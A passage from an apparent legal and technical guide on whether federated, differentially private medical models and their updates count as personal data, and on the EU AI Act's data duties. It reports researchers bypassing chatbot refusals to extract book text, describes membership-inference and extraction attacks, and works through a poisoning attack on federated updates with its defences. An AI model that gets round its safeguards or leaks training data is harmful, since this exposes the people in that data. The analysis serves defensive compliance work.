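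Others object on different grounds. Latvia told the Council of the EU that an exception for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's education unions, urged governments to reject the Irish draft because it would let technology companies train AI on students' and teachers' data. Kitson's *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (2026) reported on 26 November that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish financial services opposed allowing AI development without consent. The survey covers one industry in one country, but its respondents would have to apply the rule, and their employers might benefit from it.

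None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, which it must do before it can negotiate a final text with the Council.

The sleep project has little reason to wait for the Council's exception, which covers sensitive data that enters a training set by accident. The hospitals would be using health data on purpose, so even if the text passed unchanged, they would still need explicit consent, a research law or another existing exception.

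## Judging whether updates and trained models are still personal data

If the finished sleep apnoea model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it. The coordinating company could then store the model, sell it and send it anywhere without a lawful ground, and no patient could demand that anything be erased from it. If someone could still get a patient's data out of the model, the company would need a lawful ground and an Article 9 exception even to store the model. The updates the hospitals send during training raise the same question, and the answer can differ between the hospital that sends an update and the company that receives it.

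In either case, the GDPR covers the original recordings, the training itself and any new patient's data that a doctor later enters into the model.

### The legal test

Under recital 26 of the GDPR, data is anonymous if nobody can identify a person from it by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. Identification does not require a name. In the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. For example, on a street with many people in black suits and many people walking dogs, "the person in a black suit with a dog" may describe only one person.

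The chance of identification has to be insignificant in practice, but it does not have to be zero. The Court of Justice accepts that it is insignificant if identifying someone would be impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or would break the law. The EDPB reads these exceptions narrowly. A legal ban counts for little if there is evidence that the people concerned ignore it, and a contract does not count as a legal ban. A clause forbidding the coordinating company to reconstruct patients' records would therefore help the hospitals' case but would not be enough on its own. The hospitals also cannot rely on the company having no motive to identify patients, because motives change and people can identify others by accident. The EDPB adds that AI agents will probably make the known attacks faster and cheaper.

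In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, named three risks to check: singling out a person, linking records about the same person, and inferring something about a person. The EDPB's draft turns them into three criteria.

- **No record isolation.** The data contains no combination of values that belongs to only one person. A table of overnight recordings fails easily, because hardly any two people have the same readings all night.
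- **No linkage.** Nobody can match the data to other information about the same person. Answers to an opinion survey with no demographic details would usually pass.
- **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to learn something specific and meaningful about one person that general knowledge would not have told them.

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous, although the law firm Sidley notes in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the draft is less definite about this in some places than in others. Data that fails one criterion may still be anonymous, but its holder has to analyse whether the failure lets anyone identify a person. One identifiable person brings a whole dataset under the GDPR unless the holder handles that person's data separately. An attacker identifies someone only if they know which result is right. For example, someone who estimates the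 salaries of all employees of a large organisation and gets one right, without knowing which, has identified nobody.

### What a developer has to prove about a model

In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model built to imitate one person's voice, for example, is never anonymous. Other models are anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood, for every person in the training data, both of someone extracting their personal data from the model's parameters and of someone obtaining it, intentionally or not, from the model's answers.

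How much testing this takes depends partly on who can access the model. The EDPB accepts that authorities may expect less testing of a model that only a company's own employees can reach than of one anyone can download. Buyers of the sleep model hold its parameters if the coordinating company sells it as software that runs on their computers, but can only query it if the company hosts it.

The Board also lists evidence that authorities may ask for:

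- how the developer chose the data sources and kept out personal data it did not need;
- whether it pseudonymised, anonymised or filtered the records first, and if not, why not;
- training methods that make memorisation less likely, such as regularisation (which discourages a model from fitting single examples too closely) and, "crucially", differential privacy;
- limits on what the model can output, which do nothing against someone who holds the parameters;
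- audits and code reviews showing that the engineers built what they had designed;
- attacks that the developer ran on the model, with who ran them, when, how thoroughly and with what result;
- the impact assessment, the data protection officer's advice, the ratio of training data to parameters and the information given to buyers.

None of these items is decisive, and a developer can use other methods that protect people equally well. But a developer that cannot document its claim may breach the GDPR's accountability principle for that reason alone.

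The ratio of data to parameters gives a quick first check on whether a model could have memorized personal data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that held for a sleep model with a million parameters, it could store about 60 bits for each of the 60,000 people. That is far too little for an overnight recording but more than enough for a patient's age, sex and blood pressure, which take about 16 bits. A model's small size therefore doesn't prove that it is anonymous if it was trained on short rows of patient data.

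### Hamburg's view that language models store no personal data

The Hamburg data protection authority took a more lenient position in its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. It argued that a language model contains no personal data, so merely storing the model does not count as processing personal data. A language model splits text into tokens, and training turns the relationships between them into numbers. The authority reasoned that the tokens carry no information about a particular person, unlike an IP address, which points to one connection. It added that a model may output someone's name and birthday by chance, and that attacks to recover training text would often take disproportionate effort.

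Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that people could claim access to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, or their erasure, but had no such rights over the model itself. It accepted that the GDPR covers training on personal data.

The EDPB gave a different answer five months later. It said that information can relate to a person even if it is stored in a form nobody can read directly, and that a model's parameters may have "absorbed" personal data that someone can later extract. Research had already weakened the argument about effort. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data word for word, some of which contained people's contact details.

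A German court has since rejected similar reasoning in a copyright case. In a dispute between the music rights society GEMA and OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court held in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine songs, and that storing them only as probability values made no difference. The judgment concerns copyright and came from a court of first instance, so it does not settle what counts as personal data. A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of the pictures used to train it.

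Hamburg's strongest argument is about effort, because the legal test depends on effort. But the effort has to be shown for each model, which a rule for all language models does not do. The argument from tokens would not help the sleep project much, since its network takes a patient's measurements as numbers, not as fragments of words.

### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

A hospital can usually identify the patient behind a coded record, but the recipient may not be able to. The Court of Justice ruled on how the law treats that situation on 4 September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks.

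After the Single Resolution Board (SRB) took over the Spanish bank Banco Popular, it commissioned Deloitte to assess whether shareholders and creditors would have done better in ordinary insolvency proceedings (Chiara, 2025). The SRB asked them for comments, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to Deloitte. Only the SRB could match a code to a name. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed with them.

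The Court held that pseudonymised data can stop being personal for a recipient that has no realistic means of identifying anyone, a point *Pseudonymisation* (Wery, 2025) stresses. But it held that the SRB still had to name Deloitte as a recipient, because the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and at that moment the data was personal for the SRB.

The case fell under the EU institutions' own data protection regulation, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

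### A coordinator that sees only summed updates

The ruling seems to help the coordinating company, because with secure aggregation the company receives only the sum of six updates, without names or patient numbers, and has no access to the hospitals' files. Four points limit this benefit.

The company has to consider what it could extract from the sum by its own means. If the network is small and the organisations add no noise, an honest coordinator can recover some of the training records from the sum, and a dishonest one can recover most of them. The recovered records have no names, but a dozen precise measurements probably match only one of the 60,000 people, and anyone who knows a few of the values could identify the patient. So secure aggregation alone does not make the sum anonymous for a small network.

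Whether updates count as personal data also depends on the organisation's role. Under the EDPB's draft, an organisation that handles data on a controller's behalf has to judge the data from the controller's point of view. A university that only averages the updates on the hospitals' instructions would therefore hold personal data if the hospitals do, even if it could not identify any patient. A company that sets its own purposes judges the data by its own means of identifying people. A neutral contractor can therefore have more duties under the GDPR than a company that wants to sell the model, even though the contractor protects patients better. This is odd, but without the rule a controller could avoid its duties by outsourcing the work.

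According to the EDPB, if an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the people in it, the data is personal for both of them during that transfer, even if it was not personal for the organisation before. In each round of federated learning, the company sends every hospital a new model, which reflects the summed update. A hospital holds patient records and knows its own update, so it has far more information to start with than the company does. The company would have to show that no hospital could use what it knows to identify another hospital's patients.

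Anonymity does not release the company from joint control, because a company can be a joint controller without access to the data. The company would still share responsibility for the processing inside the hospitals during training. By the reasoning in the SRB case, the hospitals should also name the company as a recipient in their notices, even if it cannot identify anyone.

### The proposed article and the EDPB's guidelines

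The European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data so that the same data could be personal from one party's point of view and not from another's. It also wanted the power to decide when pseudonymised data is no longer personal. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported. They also thought the Commission should not decide the law's scope alone. The Council's first compromise text dropped both proposals, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*.

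Some of this returned in the position that the member states agreed in October 2026. Cornelißen describes a new Article 25a with three rules:

- Pseudonymised data is not personal data for a third party that cannot identify the person behind it.
- If that third party passes the data to someone who can, the GDPR applies again.
- Anyone who processes the data on behalf of a controller always stays under the GDPR.

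The Council's text also asks the EDPB to explain how to pseudonymise and anonymise data in practice. The article would largely confirm the SRB ruling and the EDPB's reading of it, so it would change little for the sleep project. It is still only a negotiating position.

The EDPB can also still change its draft guidance on anonymisation, which was open for consultation from 8 July to 30 October 2026. The draft is not binding, but for now it is the best indication of how authorities will judge a claim of anonymity.

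The draft of EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) predates the SRB judgment. According to *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*, by the legal technology society SCL, data remains personal under the draft if the controller "or someone else" can link it back to a person. That test is too broad after the judgment. The Board collected views on the ruling at an event for outside experts and companies, and says they will inform its work (EDPB, 2026). In early 2026 it was still revising the guidelines. Anyone who relies on the 2025 draft should also read the judgment.

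### How differential privacy does on the three risks

The Working Party's 2014 opinion on anonymisation techniques has a table that asks of each technique whether each risk remains. Three of its rows are:

| Technique | Singling out | Linking | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| k-anonymity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Differential privacy | May not | May not | May not |

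A dataset is k-anonymous if each person in it has the same identifying details, such as age band and postcode area, as at least k − 1 others. Differential privacy did best in the Working Party's table, but the table's wording, "may not", is cautious. The Working Party had in mind a database that answers questions with added noise, and it warned that many answers together could reveal a person. Nobody was yet training neural networks with differential privacy on any scale.

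*Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2020) replaces the earlier hedged answer with a proof. In its definition, an attacker sees the published result and writes a description of a person, such as "a woman born on 3 May 1961 whose oxygen level fell to 81%". The description isolates someone if it fits exactly one person in the data. This can easily happen by luck. A description that fits one person in 60,000 has about a 37% chance of fitting exactly one of 60,000 people, even if the attacker has not seen the published result. So an attack counts only if the description is so specific that it would hardly ever isolate anybody by luck.

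They proved that differential privacy prevents attacks of this kind, as long as δ is very small. They also proved that k-anonymity does not, because an attacker can succeed about 37% of the time against k-anonymous tables built in common ways. The Working Party's "No" in the second row was wrong, at least under this definition.

A short argument shows what the result means in numbers. Let w be the share of the population that a description fits. Suppose the developer removes one patient and trains the model without her. A description based on that model cannot depend on her data, so the chance that it fits her is w. Putting her data back can raise the chance to at most e^ε × w + δ. Adding this up over all n patients gives:

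chance of singling someone out ≤ n × (e^ε × w + δ)

The table applies the formula to the 60,000 people in the running example and a description that fits one person in a billion.

| Case | ε | δ | Chance of singling someone out, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker who never sees the model | – | – | 0.006% |
| Running example | 1.26 | 0.00001 | 60% |
| The same training, with a smaller δ | 1.74 | 0.000000001 | 0.04% |
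| Training with an ε of 8 at a δ of 0.00001, restated with the smaller δ | about 11 | 0.000000001 | No useful limit |

The second and third rows describe the same model. Almost all of the 60% comes from δ, so the hospitals have good reason to ask for the guarantee at several values of δ before they accept a claim about singling out. In the last row, the formula gives a result above 100%, so it sets no useful limit there, but it does for more specific descriptions. For a description that fits one person in a trillion, the limit is about 0.4%. A whole overnight recording is much more specific than that, so even this weak setting protects against reconstructing one.

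Cohen and Nissim's proof also has limits. It assumes that the people in the data are drawn independently from a population, which isn't true of relatives who attend the same sleep clinic, and that the attacker knows the population but has no inside information about any one patient. Under their definition, two results that are each safe alone can reveal a person when combined. They therefore treat the definition as a minimum requirement for an anonymous dataset, and don't conclude that differential privacy satisfies the GDPR. The theorem holds for any fixed ε as the dataset grows, so a developer can't use it to judge whether an ε of 8 is too high.

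**Linking.** The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows. An attacker who combines the sleep model with a leaked patient list or the app company's user accounts can learn no more from the model about whether a patient took part than ε and δ allow. The attacker can still link the leaked list to other files.

**Inference.** At any value of ε, differential privacy still allows someone to learn a general pattern, such as the link between snoring and apnoea, and apply it to one person. The Working Party's definition of inference covered deducing one attribute from others with significant probability, which could be read to include this. The EDPB's draft leaves it out. In one of the draft's examples, a bank uses anonymised data on old loans to conclude that a new applicant is a bad risk. The conclusion is personal data about the applicant, but it does not make the old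 loan data personal.

The EDPB suggests separating the two kinds of inference by producing the data twice, once with the person's record and once without it. If an inference about the person works equally well both times, it comes from the population at large. This test is almost the definition of differential privacy, which limits the difference for every possible inference at once. The draft sets no numerical limit on the acceptable difference.

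### What attacks recover from finished models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial chatbots the opening of a book, asked them to continue, and measured how much of the book they reproduced nearly word for word in long passages. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The companies have since replaced all four models. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, whose parameters anyone can download, could reproduce 42% of the same book in 50-token passages, each at least half the time.

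The results show that a model can hold long texts in its parameters, but not that it holds each record it has seen. Famous books appear many times in training data, while a patient's record usually appears once.

Membership inference is a better guide to the risk for records that appear only once. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on language models with up to a billion parameters. The attack trains many similar models with and without a given text and compares their behaviour with the target model's. It worked, but under realistic conditions its ranking accuracy stayed below 0.7 (0.5 is chance).

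Those models trained on tens of millions of texts, most of them only once. A sleep model would train on the data of 60,000 people about a hundred times, which gives it many more chances to memorise it. A good result on a large language model is therefore weak evidence about a small medical one.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than it seems. The EDPB accepts it only as evidence that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. Suppose an auditor tests 3,000 randomly chosen patients and the attack finds none of them. By a standard statistical rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that the attack would find at most one patient in 1,000, or up to 60 of the 60,000. A random sample may also include few patients with rare conditions, who are the most exposed. The legal test applies to each person, so an average is weak evidence that the model meets it.

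In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-examined five defences that had no mathematical guarantee. Earlier tests had underestimated the leakage by a factor of about ten, mainly because they used weak attacks and averaged the leakage over everyone in the data. DP-SGD did better than all five defences, even with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless.

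In a 2024 paper, Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that even a successful membership inference attack cannot prove that a developer used someone's data, because nobody can check how often the attack would falsely indicate that a model was trained on that data. This matters to a patient who wants to sue, but less when judging anonymity, because there the developer has to show that the risk is insignificant.

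### Three versions of the sleep model

| Version | What the coordinator receives | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning only | Personal data | Treat as personal data |
| Federated, with an ε of 1.26 per person | Probably anonymous for the coordinator, if it sees only noisy sums | Good case for anonymity |
| Federated, with an ε of 8 per person | Treat as personal data | Treat as personal data unless strong tests show otherwise |

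**Federated learning only.** Individual updates from a small network are personal data, because the company could rebuild patients' records from them. Secure aggregation makes that harder, but still too likely for the updates to count as anonymous. Keeping the recordings in the hospitals does not stop the finished model from memorising them, so the company would have to rely entirely on tests to show that the model is anonymous, and those tests cover only known attacks. A large network that each hospital trains for hundreds of steps between rounds would leak less and might count as anonymous, but the company would have to prove it.

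The guarantee, with an ε of 1.26, covers both the noisy sums from the 10,000 steps and the finished model, so the same argument applies to both. Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a certain politician's data was in the training set. Leaving δ aside, seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most 0.35%. That is hard to call significant, and membership reveals little anyway, because the politician could have been a patient at any of five hospitals or a user of the app.

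This depends on the company stating the guarantee with a very small δ and showing that it covers all of a person's recordings. The case is weaker where ε is higher. ε is about 2.5 for someone whose data two organisations hold, and about 3.5 if the other five organisations collude with the company. The hospitals can make that collusion unlikely with contracts and audits but cannot rule it out. A hospital's own update is still personal data for the hospital, because it has the recordings the update came from.

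**With an ε of 8**, the journalist's 0.1% could in theory rise to 75%, though the realistic figure is probably much lower. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) found, in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, that even extremely large values of ε stopped attackers from reconstructing scans, with almost no loss of accuracy. So the company could argue convincingly that nobody will extract a recording from the model. But it could not argue from ε that nobody will find out who was in the data. The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks to test, so the company would need good results from outside testers on the most exposed patients.

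At an ε of 8, the company's safer choice is to keep the lawful ground, the notices and the transfer contract in place for the model too, and to host it instead of handing out the parameters. If the model is in fact anonymous, this creates some unnecessary paperwork, but wrongly treating it as anonymous would mean the company had sold patients' health data without a lawful ground.

The EDPB recommends that organisations recheck their anonymised data from time to time, because attacks improve. If a company relies on tests to show that a model is anonymous, each new attack is a reason to repeat them. A sound differential privacy guarantee does not weaken as attacks improve, so the company should instead watch for reports of bugs in the library that added the noise.

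## Preparing training data for the EU AI Act

The AI Act's data rules apply to the sleep apnoea model even if the finished model is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. These rules concern data quality and cover the Californian records as well as the European ones. As the provider, the coordinating company has to show that 60,000 people's records were good enough to train on, although it has never seen any of them. The noise added by differential privacy also makes it harder to tell whether the model works equally well for everyone.

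### General-purpose models and high-risk systems

The Act has separate data duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. Under Article 53(1)(d), providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The provider gives the amount of each type of data in broad ranges, names the large public datasets it used and lists the web domains it took most from. It also states whether it used licensed data, its own users' data or artificial data, and how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The summary does not list individual works or people.

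This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Older models have until 2 August 2027, and the AI Omnibus did not change either date. Neither federated learning nor differential privacy removes the duty, because a provider can describe its partners' data without holding it, and differential privacy does not change where the data came from.

The sleep model does only one task, so it is not a general-purpose model. If the company built it on someone else's general-purpose model, that model's provider would have to publish the summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company would have to publish one for its own training data only if its training used more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

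Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data used to train high-risk systems. The provider shows evidence of compliance to certifiers and authorities but does not have to publish it.

### Dates after the AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as software that screens job applicants, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For regulated products, including the sleep model, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time. That is fair for Article 10's quality criteria, which stayed the same, but the Omnibus did widen the right to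 use sensitive data for bias checks.

A company that sells its first unit before 2 August 2028 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. If the system is intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, the provider must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. It is unclear whether retraining on new patients' data counts as a significant change, so the sleep company should not rely on this exemption.

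By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify which requirements it will relax for products whose own safety law protects people equally well. Articles 10 and 15 are among those it can relax. The EU's medical device rules have nothing on training data as detailed as Article 10, so a full exemption from that article looks unlikely.

The Act does not regulate development work before a product goes on sale, but Article 10 applies to the data the provider used in that work. The provider therefore needs records from the first day of the project, because nobody can reliably reconstruct two years later how a hospital cleaned its recordings.

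### What Article 10 requires

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text. Article 10 applies to the data used for training, tuning and the final test.

| Duty | In the sleep project | Effect of the two techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Record the data's origin and, for personal data, the original purpose | Hospitals recorded patients to treat them; app users recorded themselves | None |
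| Manage labelling, cleaning and other preparation | Six teams prepare the data separately | Federated learning makes it harder |
| State what the data should measure | A phone's sensors stand in for a clinic's equipment | None |
| Assess whether there is enough suitable data | 10,000 people at each organisation | Federated learning brings in more data; noise raises the amount needed |
| Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible | Half the people are Californians, but the product is for the EU | Federated learning widens the mix but hides errors from the provider |
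| Look for harmful bias, then prevent or reduce it | Accuracy may differ by age, sex or skin colour | Both make it harder |

Datasets must be free of errors "to the best extent possible", so a few wrong labels do not make a dataset unlawful. Datasets can also meet the criteria in combination, so in a federated project no single hospital needs a representative set of patients if the six organisations have one between them.

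The data must also fit where and how buyers will use the system. A provider that trained and tested its system on data from that setting is presumed to meet this requirement, according to DATUREX's *Recital 122*. The sleep company should therefore test the model on European patients like those its customers treat, not only on a random sixth of its data.

An independent certifier will check all this as part of the medical device assessment. Amended Article 43(3) and Annex VII of the Act give the certifier full access to the datasets where its task requires it, by remote connection if necessary. The company cannot grant that access alone, so its contracts with the hospitals have to provide for it. If the certifier finds that the training data does not meet the requirements, the company must retrain the model before it applies again. Retraining on the same patients could raise their ε from 1.26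 to about 2.5.

### The missing standards

A company can show that it complies by following a harmonised standard, which Europe's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following the standard creates a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal cites it, as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. In July 2026, the standards on datasets (prEN 18284), bias (prEN 18283) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282) were still in development, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. A standard on quality management, EN 18286, was already out.

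In October 2025 the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC agreed exceptional measures to finish the AI Act standards by the end of 2026, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

The dataset standard will define ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a set of slides by Davenport, the convenor of the responsible working group, outlines a June 2025 draft that follows a dataset from planning to retirement. Davenport also asks how anyone can standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary", the test for when a provider may use sensitive data.

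*Standardised bias?* doubts that standards bodies should decide questions of bias, because of limits on their expertise, their legitimacy and their ability to protect fundamental rights. The objection is strong for bias, because how large an accuracy gap to tolerate between two groups is a political choice, but weaker for datasets, where much of the work is good record-keeping. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how these bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

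For now the sleep company can follow the ISO/IEC 5259 series of international standards on data quality. This would not create a legal presumption that the company complies with the Act, but it would have a recognised method to show the certifier.

### Vouching for data the provider cannot see

Recital 69 of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 69* page, describes federated learning without naming it. Among the measures that can support data minimisation and data protection by design, it lists technology that allows "algorithms to be brought to the data", so that nobody has to send or copy the raw records. This is "without prejudice to the requirements on data governance". Federated learning can therefore help a provider comply with data protection law, but it does not reduce what Article 10 requires.

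Bürgler (2025), in *Federated Learning*, examines that gap and concludes that the drafters mainly had centralised training in mind. Federated learning can give a model more varied data, because organisations that would not share their records may agree to train on them. But the provider has to judge the quality and bias of that data indirectly, and Article 10 does not specify which indirect methods are enough. Bürgler notes that bias can arise when large participants dominate the average, when the participants do not represent the population, or when their sensors differ in quality. Bürgler calls for a flexible reading of the Act or, failing that, a separate set of rules for federated learning.

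Federated learning probably does not need a separate set of rules. The coordinator cannot see the data, but each hospital can see its own, and Article 10 requires governance of the datasets without saying that the provider must carry out every check itself. A sleep specialist in a hospital is better placed to find a wrong diagnosis there than an engineer in California. Liability is the harder problem. The provider is liable for a hospital's mistakes, while a hospital that only supplies model updates has no duty of its own under Article 10. Their written agreement has to set out the hospital's duties, and the Omnibus now lets authorities fine a provider that has no such agreement.

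The agreement could require four kinds of check.

**A shared schema.** All six organisations have to define each input and each label in the same way. Sleep clinics grade apnoea by how many times an hour breathing stops or becomes shallow. Some clinics count a shallow breath when blood oxygen falls by 3%, others only when it falls by 4%. Suppose a patient has 18 events an hour in one night under the 3% rule and 11 under the 4% rule. The usual threshold for moderate apnoea is 15, so one hospital would label the patient moderate and the other mild, and nobody could tell why from the model updates. The app company has a worse problem because it has no diagnoses from doctors and would have to rely on what users report about themselves.

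**Local quality checks.** The company can write a program that each organisation runs on its own records to find impossible values, gaps and duplicates. Software cannot tell whether a diagnosis is right, so a second specialist at each hospital should rescore a random sample. If the specialist finds 10 wrong labels in 200 nights, the hospital's true error rate is probably between about 2% and 9%.

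**Federated statistics.** Each organisation computes totals and sends only those. Suppose the six test sets contain 1,500 women with apnoea, of whom the model detects 1,050, and 4,500 men, of whom it detects 3,825. The model detects 70% of affected women and 85% of affected men. A pooled test would give exactly the same rates, because a rate needs only the totals. Bürgler describes a system called PrivFairFL that computes such figures with cryptography and added noise. The article also describes training methods that minimise the error for the worst-served mix of participants, though these do not correct the data itself. Federated statistics reveal only the problems that someone thought to check for, so they could miss, for example, that one hospital's recordings all start an hour late.

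**Outside verification.** Under *Recital 67*, a provider can use third parties that offer certified checks of data governance and dataset integrity. An auditor who visited all six sites would be the only person to see all the data. Each EU hospital would still need a lawful way under the GDPR to give the auditor access to its data.

### Poisoned data behind masked updates

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, in which someone plants false training data, and confidentiality attacks, which try to extract information. These aims conflict in a federated project, because inspecting each organisation's update is a good defence against poisoning, but secure aggregation protects the data by hiding each update in a sum.

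In the earlier example, the six organisations sent changes of +0.06, +0.02, +0.04, +0.03, −0.01 and +0.10 to one number in the model, for an average of +0.04. Suppose a hacker breaks into the app company's systems and replaces its +0.10 with −0.50, so the average falls to −0.06. A coordinator that sees all six values notices the outlier, or avoids most of the damage by taking the median, which is +0.025. With secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only the total of −0.36 and cannot tell which organisation sent what.

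There are several ways to ease the conflict, each with a cost:

- **Cap the updates before masking them.** With a cap of 0.10, the hacker could send at most −0.10, and the average would still be slightly positive. But a hacked participant can ignore the cap, so the protocol should make each one prove cryptographically that it stayed within the limit. Such proofs reveal nothing else about the update, but they take extra computation.
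- **Add up the updates in two groups of three.** The coordinator can compare the totals and see which group looks wrong. But it would then need only two accomplices, instead of five, to expose the third member's update.
- **Inspect the updates inside a trusted execution environment.** The hardware can check each update and release only the sum, provided that everyone trusts it.
- **Test the model regularly on separate data.** Bürgler reports that pausing after each round for a central test leaves participants idle, and that this idle time accounts for about 31% of total power use. Testing every hundredth round would be cheaper over 10,000 rounds. A test can miss a hidden fault that affects only patients with one unusual feature.

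Differential privacy also gives some protection against poisoning, because it limits the effect of an invented patient's record just as it does a real one's. At an ε of 1.26, one false record can raise the chance of any particular result by a factor of at most about 3.5, leaving δ aside. Ten false records have a combined ε of 12.6, which makes the limit meaningless. The protection also fails if an attacker who controls the hospital's software switches off the clipping.

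Article 15 requires these measures only "where appropriate", which leaves room for judgement. Six known institutions under contract are more likely to make a mistake, such as using the wrong unit of measurement, than to attack the model deliberately. Secure aggregation with capped updates, proofs and regular tests is therefore a defensible choice. Each organisation should also keep signed logs of its own updates so that an investigator can trace a fault. The company should record its reasons for choosing these measures in the risk management file that the Act requires.

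### When Article 4a allows sensitive data

Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high on dark skin. A model that relies on falls in oxygen could therefore miss apnoea in Black patients more often, and the company would need data on ethnicity or skin colour to find out. The GDPR bans the use of ethnic data unless an exception applies. Article 4a of the AI Act provides one for finding and correcting bias. It replaces Article 10(5) and is already available, although the high-risk duties start later. It does not cover ordinary training, and anyone relying on it still needs a lawful ground under Article 6 of the GDPR.

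The provider may use sensitive data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if all six conditions hold.

- **(a) No other data would work.** The provider has to consider artificial and anonymised data first. Artificial nights generated from mostly light-skinned patients would probably not show the oximeter problem, so the company has a good argument here.
- **(b) Technical limits on reuse, with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures.** Federated learning, pseudonymisation and noise all help to meet this condition.
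- **(c) Strict control and documentation of access.** Only authorised people bound to confidentiality may see the data. Neither technique replaces the access log.
- **(d) No access by other parties.** Nobody may transmit or transfer the data to them either.
- **(e) Deletion.** The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A hospital that holds ethnicity in its care records would delete the test copy and keep the care record.
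- **(f) Written reasons.** The GDPR records of processing must explain why the sensitive data was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

Amended Article 10(1) lists these conditions among the quality criteria for datasets. They arguably also apply to bias tests on the Californian hospitals' records, even though the GDPR does not.

#### Who may rely on it

Article 4a(1) lets providers of high-risk systems use the data. In the sleep project, the provider is the company, but only the hospitals hold patient records. The Omnibus added Article 4a(2), which extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. A hospital that buys the finished software can use the exception to test the software for bias on its own patients. Before the purchase, the hospital is not a deployer, and the text does not clearly cover it.

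The most workable arrangement is for each hospital to run the bias test as the company's processor, following the company's written instructions. The company, as provider, would rely on Article 4a. The hospitals would be processors only for the test, since they and the company are probably joint controllers for the training. No authority appears to have approved this arrangement, so the hospitals should either ask their data protection authority or use explicit consent or a research exception instead.

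Condition (d) makes more sense as a ban on passing the data on than as a ban on access by anyone except the provider. The second reading would count a hospital that keeps the records as one of the "other parties" and so rule out nearly every test on hospital data, which can hardly be the aim. If the condition bans passing the data on, a local test complies better than a central one, because the ethnic data stays at the hospital and only totals leave.

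A total can still identify someone. If a hospital reports that the model missed one of its two Black patients with severe apnoea, a colleague may know who that is. The hospitals should send totals only through secure aggregation, set a minimum group size and add noise.

### What noise does to a bias check

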